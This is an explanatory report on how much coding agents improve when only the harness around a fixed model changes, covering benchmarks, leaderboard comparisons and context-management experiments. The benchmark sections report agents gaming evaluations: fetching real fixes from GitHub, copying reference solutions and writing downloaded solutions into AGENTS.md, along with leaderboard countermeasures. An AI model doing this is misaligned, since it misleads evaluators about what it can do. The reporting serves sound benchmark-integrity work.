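# How much coding agents improve when only the software around the model changes

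## What is a harness, and what does it mean to improve one while the model stays fixed?

A coding agent is a program that works on a software task over many steps, reading and changing files and running commands until the job seems done. It consists of a language model and a harness. The model is a neural network that can only take in text and produce more text. The harness is the rest of the agent: the instructions, the tools, the record of earlier work and the rules for when to stop. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Other harnesses include OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source programs OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

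Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. After training, developers can keep changing the harness without changing the weights. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a count cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). If an agent solves more tasks after only the harness changes, the improvement came from outside the model. How much agents have improved this way is a contested empirical question.

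How much harness work improves coding agents matters most if companies or governments slow or halt the training of stronger models, as some people in the AI policy debate propose. Harness work would then be one of the remaining ways to get more out of existing models. Coding agents would keep improving for some time after a halt if harness gains were large, but most of their progress would stop if the gains were small.

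### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a Python function, `final_price(price, discount)`, where `discount` is a percentage. A developer notices that `final_price(40, 0)` fails with the error "discount missing" when it should return 40, and asks a coding agent to fix it. The example is invented, but it follows the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's harness. Other harnesses work in much the same way.

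The harness first assembles one long text from its standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may request, a note on the current folder and the folders the agent may write to, and finally the developer's complaint. The model receives this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The model's first reply is a request to search the project for the phrase "discount missing". The model can only produce text, so it writes the request in an agreed format that the harness recognises. The harness runs the search, appends the result (a line in a file called `prices.py`) to the text so far, and sends the whole text to the model again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it has only this text to work from.

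The second reply is a request to read the file. The faulty line is `if not discount`. Python treats zero as false, so the line handles a discount of zero as if there were no discount. The third reply is a request to change the line to `if discount is None`, and the harness makes the edit. The fourth is a request to run the project's tests. One test fails because it passes an empty string as the discount and expects the old error, which the new line no longer raises. The fifth reply is a request to widen the condition to cover the empty string, and the sixth is a request to run the tests again, which now pass. The seventh is only a message telling the developer what changed. In Bolin's account, a reply without a tool request ends the turn.

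With the same model weights, a different harness could have changed the outcome of this run. A limit of four model calls would have ended the run with the faulty edit in place. Without a way to run tests, the model would have had no sign that its first edit broke anything, and it might well have reported success after the third call. If the test run had printed tens of thousands of lines, a harness that passed on all of them might have filled the model's context window, which is the most text the model can read at one step.

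An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which can fill its context window. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Liu and Han report that mini-SWE-agent does not shorten its history, so a run stops when the history outgrows the window.

Longer text also costs more money, because every call sends the whole text again. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, but only where the new text begins exactly as the old text did. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. A harness change can therefore affect cost even when it doesn't change the model's answers.

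### The parts of a harness

The example already contains most of the parts.

- Instructions are the standing text that opens every call and sets out how to work and what needs permission.
- Tools are the actions that the model can request, from a single command line in mini-SWE-agent to separate tools for reading, searching and editing files in Claude Code and OpenCode.
- Retrieval brings relevant material from the project into the text, either through searches that the model requests or through an index that the harness searches on its own.
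- Context management determines what stays in view as the run grows, for instance by cutting old tool output or summarising early steps.
- Checks inspect the work as it happens, for instance by looking for syntax errors after each edit.
- Retries repeat a step, or a whole attempt, that has failed.
- Limits end the run after a set number of steps, a set time or a set amount of text, whatever state the work is in.

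Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness from scratch to vary such parts one at a time. Their design shows how specific the choices are. The harness blocks edits to any file the model has not yet read. It counts identical tool requests in a row and inserts a reminder once the count passes a threshold. When the text grows long, it first replaces bulky tool output from the middle of the run with short stubs. It has the model summarise the oldest steps only if that doesn't free enough room.

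Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools, and that among them they used seven strategies for shortening the text. The designs were similar where outside constraints dominate, as with edit formats, and differed on questions such as what to keep in the model's context. These differences could mean that most harnesses are still far from the best design, but they could equally mean that many of these choices make little difference.

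Many writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and some reserve "scaffold" for what a developer puts together before the run starts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) rejects that distinction because harnesses keep reassembling that material during the run, and it uses "harness" for the whole layer.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, which requires a loop, a tool interface, active context management, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Read literally, this seems to exclude mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management but which researchers routinely treat as a harness. The broad sense, everything around the model, is more useful for asking what a fixed model gains. De Macedo rightly distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the software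 that runs an agent on a set of test tasks and grades the result.

### Which changes count

Changes to the instructions, tools, retrieval or context management count as harness changes because they leave the model's weights alone. This excludes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, and further reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's attempts score. It also excludes new model releases, even when the version number changes only slightly. Liu and Han, for example, treat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a separate model from the DeepSeek-V4-Flash that it replaced. Some harnesses also switch to another model when a step fails. De Macedo lists this among the ordinary components of a harness, but any gain that comes from switching models is not a gain from a fixed model.

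Training can fit a model's weights to a particular harness, so the two are not fully separate. According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, OpenAI trained models such as GPT-5-Codex on long coding sessions that match the Codex workflow, and Cursor trains its Composer model on traces of real use. Such models have a native harness, the one their developer ships for them, and may do worse in others. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's sessions lost as much as 29 percentage points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. A harness swap, which runs the same model on the same tasks in a different harness, can therefore favor the harness the model was trained on. The difference is a real effect of the harness on that model, but it is weak evidence that one harness is better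 designed.

It is hard to say whether using more computation counts as improving the harness. A harness can run the model on the same bug four times and keep an attempt that passes the tests. A developer can also turn up the reasoning effort, a setting that allows the model to write more intermediate text before it answers. Both methods leave the weights fixed and may well raise the score, but they use extra computation on every task, whereas a better-worded instruction can be reused with almost none. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) handles this by reporting each score for a "system", defined as a model, an effort setting and a harness together.

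That is a good convention, but it does not fully separate the harness from the amount of computation. Longer instructions add tokens to every call, and a useful new tool may lead the model to take more steps. The best available approach is to count improvements from extra attempts and longer reasoning as gains from a fixed model, and to check what each one cost. A five-point gain suggests a better harness if the cost stayed the same, but it may reflect only a larger budget if the cost quadrupled.

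### The benchmarks and their flaws

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose result passes the benchmark's tests. A "point" means one percentage point of pass rate.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to produce a change. That change must then pass every one of a set of hidden tests, including some that failed on the old code and others that already passed. The first edit to the shop's discount function would have failed a test that the old code passed.

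OpenAI published this benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which means it had been trained on those tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

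The audit identified about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set. If all of them were unsolvable, a model that hadn't memorized any answers could not score much above 84%. Yet in Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed about 93% of the 492 tasks they used. Either many of the flawed tasks are easier than the auditors thought, or the model has memorized some of the answers. This is less of a problem for comparing harnesses than for comparing models, since both harnesses use the same model and any answers it has memorized. But scores this high leave little room for a better harness to raise them.

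SWE-bench Pro was meant to be the harder successor. Scale AI, a data company, released it in September 2025 with 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. People wrote the requirements for each task. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

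In October 2026 Dan and colleagues released a repaired version with 642 tasks. They had repaired or dropped 480 of the original 731, a far larger share than OpenAI had estimated, partly because their count includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the new set. No harness can improve much on that score, so harness comparisons on this set will have to use weaker models.

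Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment where the agent works), a set of tests, and a reference solution showing that the task can be done. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard ranks pairs of harness and model. On version 2.1, it lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the reference harness from the benchmark's maintainers, each with a margin of error of about two points. A score without a named harness is therefore incomplete, and in a position paper that Liu and Han cite, Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the harness.

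The version number matters as much as the harness. The dates and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page.

| Version of Terminal-Bench | Released | Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
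| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired, time limits reset |

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed tasks whose instructions did not match their tests, tasks affected by changes in outside software, and tasks whose time or memory limits were too small for a valid solution. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1% from version 2.0 to version 2.1. Anyone who compares one harness's score on version 2.0 with another's on version 2.1 may therefore mistake the effect of these fixes for a better harness.

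Version 2.1 now leaves little room for higher scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists a best score of 87.64% on October 1 on its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page and says it no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Version 3.0 left far more room, since the best models scored about 34% when Terminal-Bench announced it.

Another flaw matters for harnesses because internet access is a harness setting. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions on 351 tasks it had "solved". With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. On a benchmark like this, adding a web search tool would look like a large improvement to the harness. Both teams now block the agent's network access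 to everything except the model.

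## How large are the reported gains from changing only the harness?

The earliest results date from October 2023 and come from models with almost no harness. Jimenez and colleagues, who created the original SWE-bench, gave each model the text of an issue and some files found by keyword search. The model had to write the whole fix in a single reply, and it could not open other files or run the code. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

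In 2024 several of the same researchers built SWE-agent, a harness whose commands for viewing, searching and editing files suit a language model. They reported that GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench with SWE-agent and 1.3% with the single-reply method. The weights were the same, so the whole 11-point gain came from the harness. The pass rate rose more than ninefold, mostly because it started so low. Later gains have had to come from improving a working loop, since a developer can move from a single reply to a loop only once.

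### Epoch AI's estimates for SWE-bench Verified

The research organisation Epoch AI has twice estimated how much the harness can change a score on SWE-bench Verified, each time for different models. Brand and Denain (2025) wrote in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a good harness can raise performance by "up to 20%". A later newsletter, *Why benchmarking is hard*, gives a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. All three figures appear to be in percentage points. The later estimates are better to quote for recent models, although Epoch AI doesn't give the underlying scores or name the harnesses.

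The figure of 20 does not match its own evidence. Brand and Denain support it with three comparisons:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, and 70.2% with a custom harness.
- GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps.
- DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's harness and 57.6% in Agentless.

The gaps are about 8, 10 and 25 points, so 20 is neither the largest of them nor typical.

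These gaps also have different causes. Anthropic reached the higher score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by sampling several attempts at each task and selecting one, so at least part of the 8 points came from extra computation. The DeepSeek comparison is between the developer's own figure and one that Epoch AI measured in a harness the model may have barely been able to use. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call their tools, and each failure counted as an unsolved task. A harness with a more familiar request format would recover those points, but by fixing a mismatch between the model and the harness rather than by improving an agent that already worked.

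*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more such comparisons. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, the harness that the benchmark's leaderboard uses for every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code.

The largest gaps in the collection come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs many models through the same few harnesses. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the project's general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These results show how badly a general-purpose harness can do at coding, but they aren't evidence that anyone knows how to improve a good coding agent by 34 points.

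### The 24-point spread on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*, a copy of the results from March 2026, lists ten harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. ForgeCode, a third-party harness, scores highest at 81.8%, followed by Meta-Harness, which was found by an automated search, at 76.4% and the commercial agent Capy at 75.3%. Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, scores 62.9%, and Anthropic's Claude Code is last at 58.0%. A web post titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) concluded from the 24-point spread that "the harness is everything" and that Anthropic ships one of the weakest harnesses for its own model.

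Both ends of that range are unreliable. ForgeCode begins each task by writing AGENTS.md, a file of notes for the agent to follow. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, in several attempts the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in this file. The Terminal-Bench team changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

By 27 April the entry's score was 79.8%, according to Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*. The correction probably explains the drop, which would equal about nine attempts if ForgeCode made the usual five at each of the 89 tasks. A later top ten in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* does not include ForgeCode, although 79.8% would have put it ninth, so the entry must have lost more points or left the leaderboard. Its score without the downloaded solutions is therefore uncertain, and rescoring can only correct the attempts in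 which somebody noticed the problem.

Besides ForgeCode, two other agents had problems with their submissions. OpenBlock's earlier submission of its agent OB-1 to Terminal-Bench 1.0 had altered the time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records that OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place. The Terminal-Bench team later discovered that OB-1's program file contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot, and said this was accidental. The team removed both agents from the leaderboard.

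These cases matter for the whole leaderboard because the competing teams ran and submitted their own results. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful attempt and has an AI judge look for copied solutions. Under the new rules, an attempt scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, and a team loses its entry if it alters the benchmark or gives its agent task-specific information. Treating the two offences differently is sensible, but both distort a comparison of harnesses equally.

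Without ForgeCode, the best harness for Opus 4.6 still leads Claude Code by about 18 points, but that gap depends on a questionable low score for Claude Code. Terminal-Bench compares the same pairs of model and harness on version 2.0 and on the repaired version 2.1. Opus 4.6 rose 12 points to 70.1% in Claude Code, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2, the reference harness. Claude Code went from trailing Terminus 2 by 5 points to leading it by 6, so the web post's verdict on Claude Code does not hold on the repaired version.

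In *Benchmarks as Software*, the paper behind version 2.1, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace most of the general rise in scores to fixing tests that had rejected valid solutions. Five such tasks account for about 63% of the change across the repaired tasks. They also describe an earlier audit by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which found that Claude Code crashed on some tasks because a standard system package was missing. Z.ai reported that fixing the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%, so some of the harness's apparent weakness came from faults in the benchmark.

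Part of Claude Code's 12-point rise may also come from a real harness improvement. The version 2.0 scores in the comparison match those on the March leaderboard to the decimal, so the team may have reused old runs. If so, the version 2.1 runs may have used a newer release of Claude Code. The published scores do not separate this effect from that of the repairs.

The version 2.1 results also don't settle whether third-party harnesses still beat Claude Code by a wide margin, since Capy, Droid and ForgeCode have no scores on that version. The later version 2.0 results for GPT-5.5 suggest a smaller advantage. In Snorkel AI's top ten, GPT-5.5 scores 84.7% in NexAU-AHE, 83.1% in Capy and 82.2% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI, each with a margin of error of about two points. The best third-party harness leads the native one by 2.5 points, which could be chance. The full range for GPT-5.5 is surely wider,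 because a top ten leaves out weak harnesses, but the top scores are the relevant ones for a developer who already uses the native harness and wants to know how much a better one would add.

### What the benchmark's own team measured

The official leaderboard for version 2.1 is more trustworthy, because a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran every entry, with five attempts at each task. Six models appear on it in both their native harness and Terminus 2.

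| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Native harness's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The typical gap is about 4 points, and the largest favors the harness Google did not build. By the published margins of error, only the gaps for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are clearly larger than chance would produce. Even these margins may be too narrow, because Terminal-Bench reports different scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI on version 2.1. The score is 67.1% in its comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.1 but 70.7% on the leaderboard.

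That comparison includes some older models with much larger gaps between harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex CLI and 54.8% in Terminus 2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% and 36.9%. For two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the repairs changed which harness scored higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7% in Terminus 2 and 47.4% in Gemini CLI on version 2.0, but 54.2% and 56.9% on version 2.1.

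Buchanan and colleagues traced the large gaps for the GPT-5.4 models mainly to time limits. More than half of the failed attempts in their runs timed out. The share was 18% in Gemini CLI and 68% in Claude Code. When they reran the GPT-5.4 models with time limits up to 32 times as long, the gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2 almost disappeared for GPT-5.4 and shrank from about 30 points to 5 for the mini model.

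Codex CLI mostly helped these models finish sooner, and it let them solve few tasks that they could never have solved in Terminus 2. That speed is a good reason for a developer waiting for a fix to prefer Codex CLI. But the 22-point gap for GPT-5.4 greatly overstates how much the harness changed what the model could solve, because the model could have closed most of the gap in Terminus 2 with more time.

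### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. One of their main pieces of evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the SEAL harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between SEAL and Claude Code.

This comparison is unfair because frontier models at any given time have similar scores almost by definition (a model with a much lower score wouldn't count as one), while nobody selected the two harnesses for being similarly good. A fair test would compare the spread among leading models with the spread among leading harnesses. The GPT-5.5 results above suggest that leading harnesses also have similar scores.

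In the team-run results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, scores vary more between models than between harnesses. The six models in the table range from 66.1% to 80.4% in Terminus 2, a spread of 14 points, while the largest gap between two harnesses for any of these models is 8 points. New models can also raise scores quickly in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solves 63.8% of the tasks in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, solves 80.4%. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the original Terminal-Bench paper also found that the choice of model matters more on average than the choice of harness.

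The GPT-5.4 models are large exceptions to the average at the standard time limit. Weaker models may also depend more on the harness, as Epoch AI concluded from running benchmarks. But these leaderboards are not good enough evidence that the harness usually matters more than the model.

### Which of these gaps are improvements?

Most of the figures above compare different teams' harnesses at one point in time, so they don't show whether any agent has improved. Measuring improvement requires comparing an earlier and a later version of the same team's harness, with the same model in both.

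Such comparisons are rare. SWE-agent roughly qualifies, because largely the same researchers devised the single-reply method it replaced. Zhang and colleagues list two more, both on Terminal-Bench 2.0. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5%. AHE, an automated method for revising harnesses, raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

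In a fourth case, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and tested key models again. It reported that performance improved "significantly" but gave no number. The upgrade also changed the test environments and token limits, so even exact scores would not show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

The next table lists the main comparisons by date. Where one team changed its own method or harness, the fourth column uses the labels "before" and "after".

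| Date | Model | Benchmark | Harnesses | Scores | Who measured | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench | Before: single reply. After: SWE-agent | 1.3%, 12.5% | SWE-agent's developers | Not stated |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | Standard; custom with several attempts | 62.3%, 70.2% | Anthropic, cited by Brand and Denain | Not stated |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent; Agentless | 23%, 33.2% | Cited by Brand and Denain | Not stated |
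| 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI's; Agentless | 33%, 57.6% | Epoch AI; DeepSeek | Not stated |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent; xAI's | 58.6%, 72–75% | Cited by Zhang and colleagues | Not stated |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subset of SWE-bench Verified | General-purpose; SWE-agent | 34%, 68% | Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL; Claude Code | 45.9%, 55.4% | Cited by Zhang and colleagues | Not stated |
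| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LangChain's, before and after | 52.8%, 66.5% | LangChain | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Code; ForgeCode | 58.0%, 81.8% (later 79.8%) | Leaderboard submissions | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Code; Capy | 58.0%, 75.3% | Leaderboard submissions | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | AHE's, before and after | 69.7%, 77.0% | AHE's developers | Not stated |
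| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2; Codex CLI | 54.8%, 77.3% | Terminal-Bench | Yes, averaged |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2; Claude Code | 63.8%, 70.1% | Terminal-Bench | Yes, averaged |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2; Gemini CLI | 54.2%, 56.9% | Terminal-Bench | Yes, averaged |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2; Codex CLI | 78.2%, 83.4% | Terminal-Bench | Five attempts per task |
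| May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2; Gemini CLI | 74.4%, 66.3% | Terminal-Bench | Five attempts per task |

At face value, scores rose by 7 to 14 points in the three before-and-after comparisons. That is a large gain for a fixed model, roughly what the Claude models gained in Terminus 2 over a few months of new releases. The gaps between different teams' harnesses range from almost nothing to 34 points. The largest gaps mostly involve a harness that did not suit the task, a model that could not use its tools, or a time limit.

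The before-and-after figures all come from the people who made the changes. Teams also have little reason to publish harness work that left their score unchanged, so the typical gain could be much smaller than 7 points.

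## How do context, retrieval, tools and planning change what the model achieves?

Leaderboards compare whole harnesses, so their scores can't isolate the effect of any one part. Several experiments from 2026 test the same model on the same tasks with and without a change to one part of the harness, or to a small group of parts. The largest effects in these experiments come from context management, but only where the model would otherwise have run out of space in its context window.

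### Making room in a small context window

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The control configuration keeps the whole conversation in the context window, as mini-SWE-agent does, so a run ends when the conversation no longer fits, even if the fix is unfinished.

In the treatment configuration, the harness starts shortening old tool results once the text fills half the context window. It leaves the four newest results whole and keeps only the beginning and end of older ones. The length allowed for an older result halves each time the number of tool results that came after it doubles. The harness doesn't change the task description or the model's replies, and it saves the full tool results elsewhere.

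The treatment also includes a detector that uses fixed rules to recognise a stalled run. Typical signs are a command that keeps failing in the same way, or repeated reading without an edit. When a rule matches, the harness adds a message telling the model to try something different. A few other rules repair predictable command mistakes, such as a test command in the wrong form. None of these rules requires an extra model call.

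Both main rules took effect in one saved run on a task from the web framework Django. At step 5 a tool returned 683 lines of output, or 26,684 characters. By step 32 the model had repeated an earlier request without changing any source code, which triggered the repetition detector. At step 33 the harness instructed the model to stop repeating itself and change its approach. At step 60 the harness began shortening results, and cut the step 5 output shown to the model to 512 characters.

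Lewis ran both configurations on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each attempt had a context window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds. The control solved 43 tasks (25%) and the treatment solved 72 (43%). Of the tasks that only one configuration solved, the treatment solved 34 and the control solved 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

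But Lewis created this shortage of space on purpose. The same model can use a window of 262,144 tokens, and the gain disappears at that size.

| Context window, in tokens | Tasks solved by the control | Tasks solved by the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Without any shortening, moving from the smallest window to the largest added 59 solved tasks. Shortening in the smallest window added 29. At the middle size, the 11-task difference is close to what chance could produce. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so other small changes may have affected the comparison between them, but the pattern is clear. Shortening helped by letting the model continue working, and it made no visible difference when the model already had room to do so.

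Results on SWE-bench Pro follow the same pattern. The treatment raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 72 out of 316 with a window of 49,152 tokens, but with the large window the control solved 101 and the treatment 99. FeatureBench, which tests building new features, is a partial exception because the treatment raised the average share of required tests passed from 24% to 31% even with the large window. However, each configuration fully solved only 5 of 183 tasks, so this is weak evidence that tidier context may help with harder tasks even before the window fills up.

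Three other open-weight models also solved more tasks with the same settings in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

Lewis tested the rules together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each. Shortening occurred in 140 of the 169 small-window runs, while the detector triggered a message in only 31. Shortening probably produced most of the gain, though the harness also rewrote commands in 117 runs, and those repairs may have contributed.

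The treatment also used more computation, with 80.7 million prompt tokens against the control's 37.8 million, mostly because its runs lasted longer. That is about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, up from 0.9 million. Lewis built the harness, chose the settings after earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, and ran each task once per configuration. These weaknesses matter less for a gain this large than they would for a gain of two or three points.

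### Five strategies for managing context

Fan and colleagues tested context management on a much larger scale, with a fixed control loop and five interchangeable strategies:

- No management, where a run that outgrows the window ends with an error.
- Stubs, where a short note replaces the body of an old tool result.
- Stubs with recall, where the harness stores the original results and the model can request them again.
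- Summaries, where the same model condenses the oldest steps in a separate call.
- A staged strategy, which combines stubs, recall and summaries.

The harness uses the staged strategy by default. In a usable window of 100,000 tokens, it starts replacing text with stubs at 60,000 tokens and uses summaries only if the text still exceeds 85,000. The simpler strategies act only at 85,000.

The harness always keeps the instructions, the task description and roughly the latest 30,000 tokens in full, including at least the last two steps. The summary has fixed headings, such as the goal, the files touched and the next step.

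Fan and colleagues ran the five strategies with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, which gives 20 settings. Two more settings removed planning and the specialised tools. The team tested all 22 settings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with four open-weight models (Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3), for a total of 176 combinations.

The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified at the smallest and largest windows.

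| Model | 32,000 tokens, no management | 32,000 tokens, staged | 128,000 tokens, no management | 128,000 tokens, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Averaged over the models and the four active strategies, context management added 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were smaller at the lower token limits and fell more slowly, from 9.5 points at 32,000 tokens to 7.5, 4.8 and 2.8 as the limit rose.

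The share of unmanaged runs that overflowed the context window fell over the same range, from 78.7% to 8.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 61.0% to 12.1% on Terminal-Bench. No managed run overflowed. Fan and colleagues also had a language model label what the agent was doing at each step. They found that managed runs went through much the same phases as unmanaged ones but lasted long enough to reach editing and testing.

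With the smallest context window, the staged strategy helped the stronger models most. Nemotron-3 550B gained 49 points and the 30B version gained 12, because a strong model can solve far more of the tasks once it has enough room in its context. At 128,000 tokens, only the 550B model's gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Using any of the four active strategies mattered much more than which one was used. Their pass rates were similar, and the staged strategy was the cheapest for seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. Recall, the most elaborate mechanism, added no measurable benefit. Stubs with recall beat plain stubs in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in 3, and in more than half of the settings that offered recall, the models never used it. A developer whose harness has no context management can therefore gain a great deal by adding it, but refining a sensible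 existing strategy seems to offer little more than lower cost.

Fan's team and Lewis used different harnesses and mostly different models, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the benefit of context management depends on a shortage of space in the context window. Neither tested a frontier model. Frontier models may gain more from it on tasks that run for many hours, and less on the short bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

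### Finding the right code

An agent usually can't read a whole project, so it has to find the few files that matter. Text search, often with a program called grep, returns every line that contains a given string or pattern. This worked for the online shop's bug because the developer quoted the error message. If the developer had said only that customers without vouchers couldn't check out, the model would have had to guess which words the code uses.

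Semantic search is meant to find relevant code even when it shares no words with the query. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the query, and the harness returns the pieces whose lists are closest to the query's. A query about vouchers could then find a discount function. The harness has to build an index of these lists in advance and update it as the code changes.

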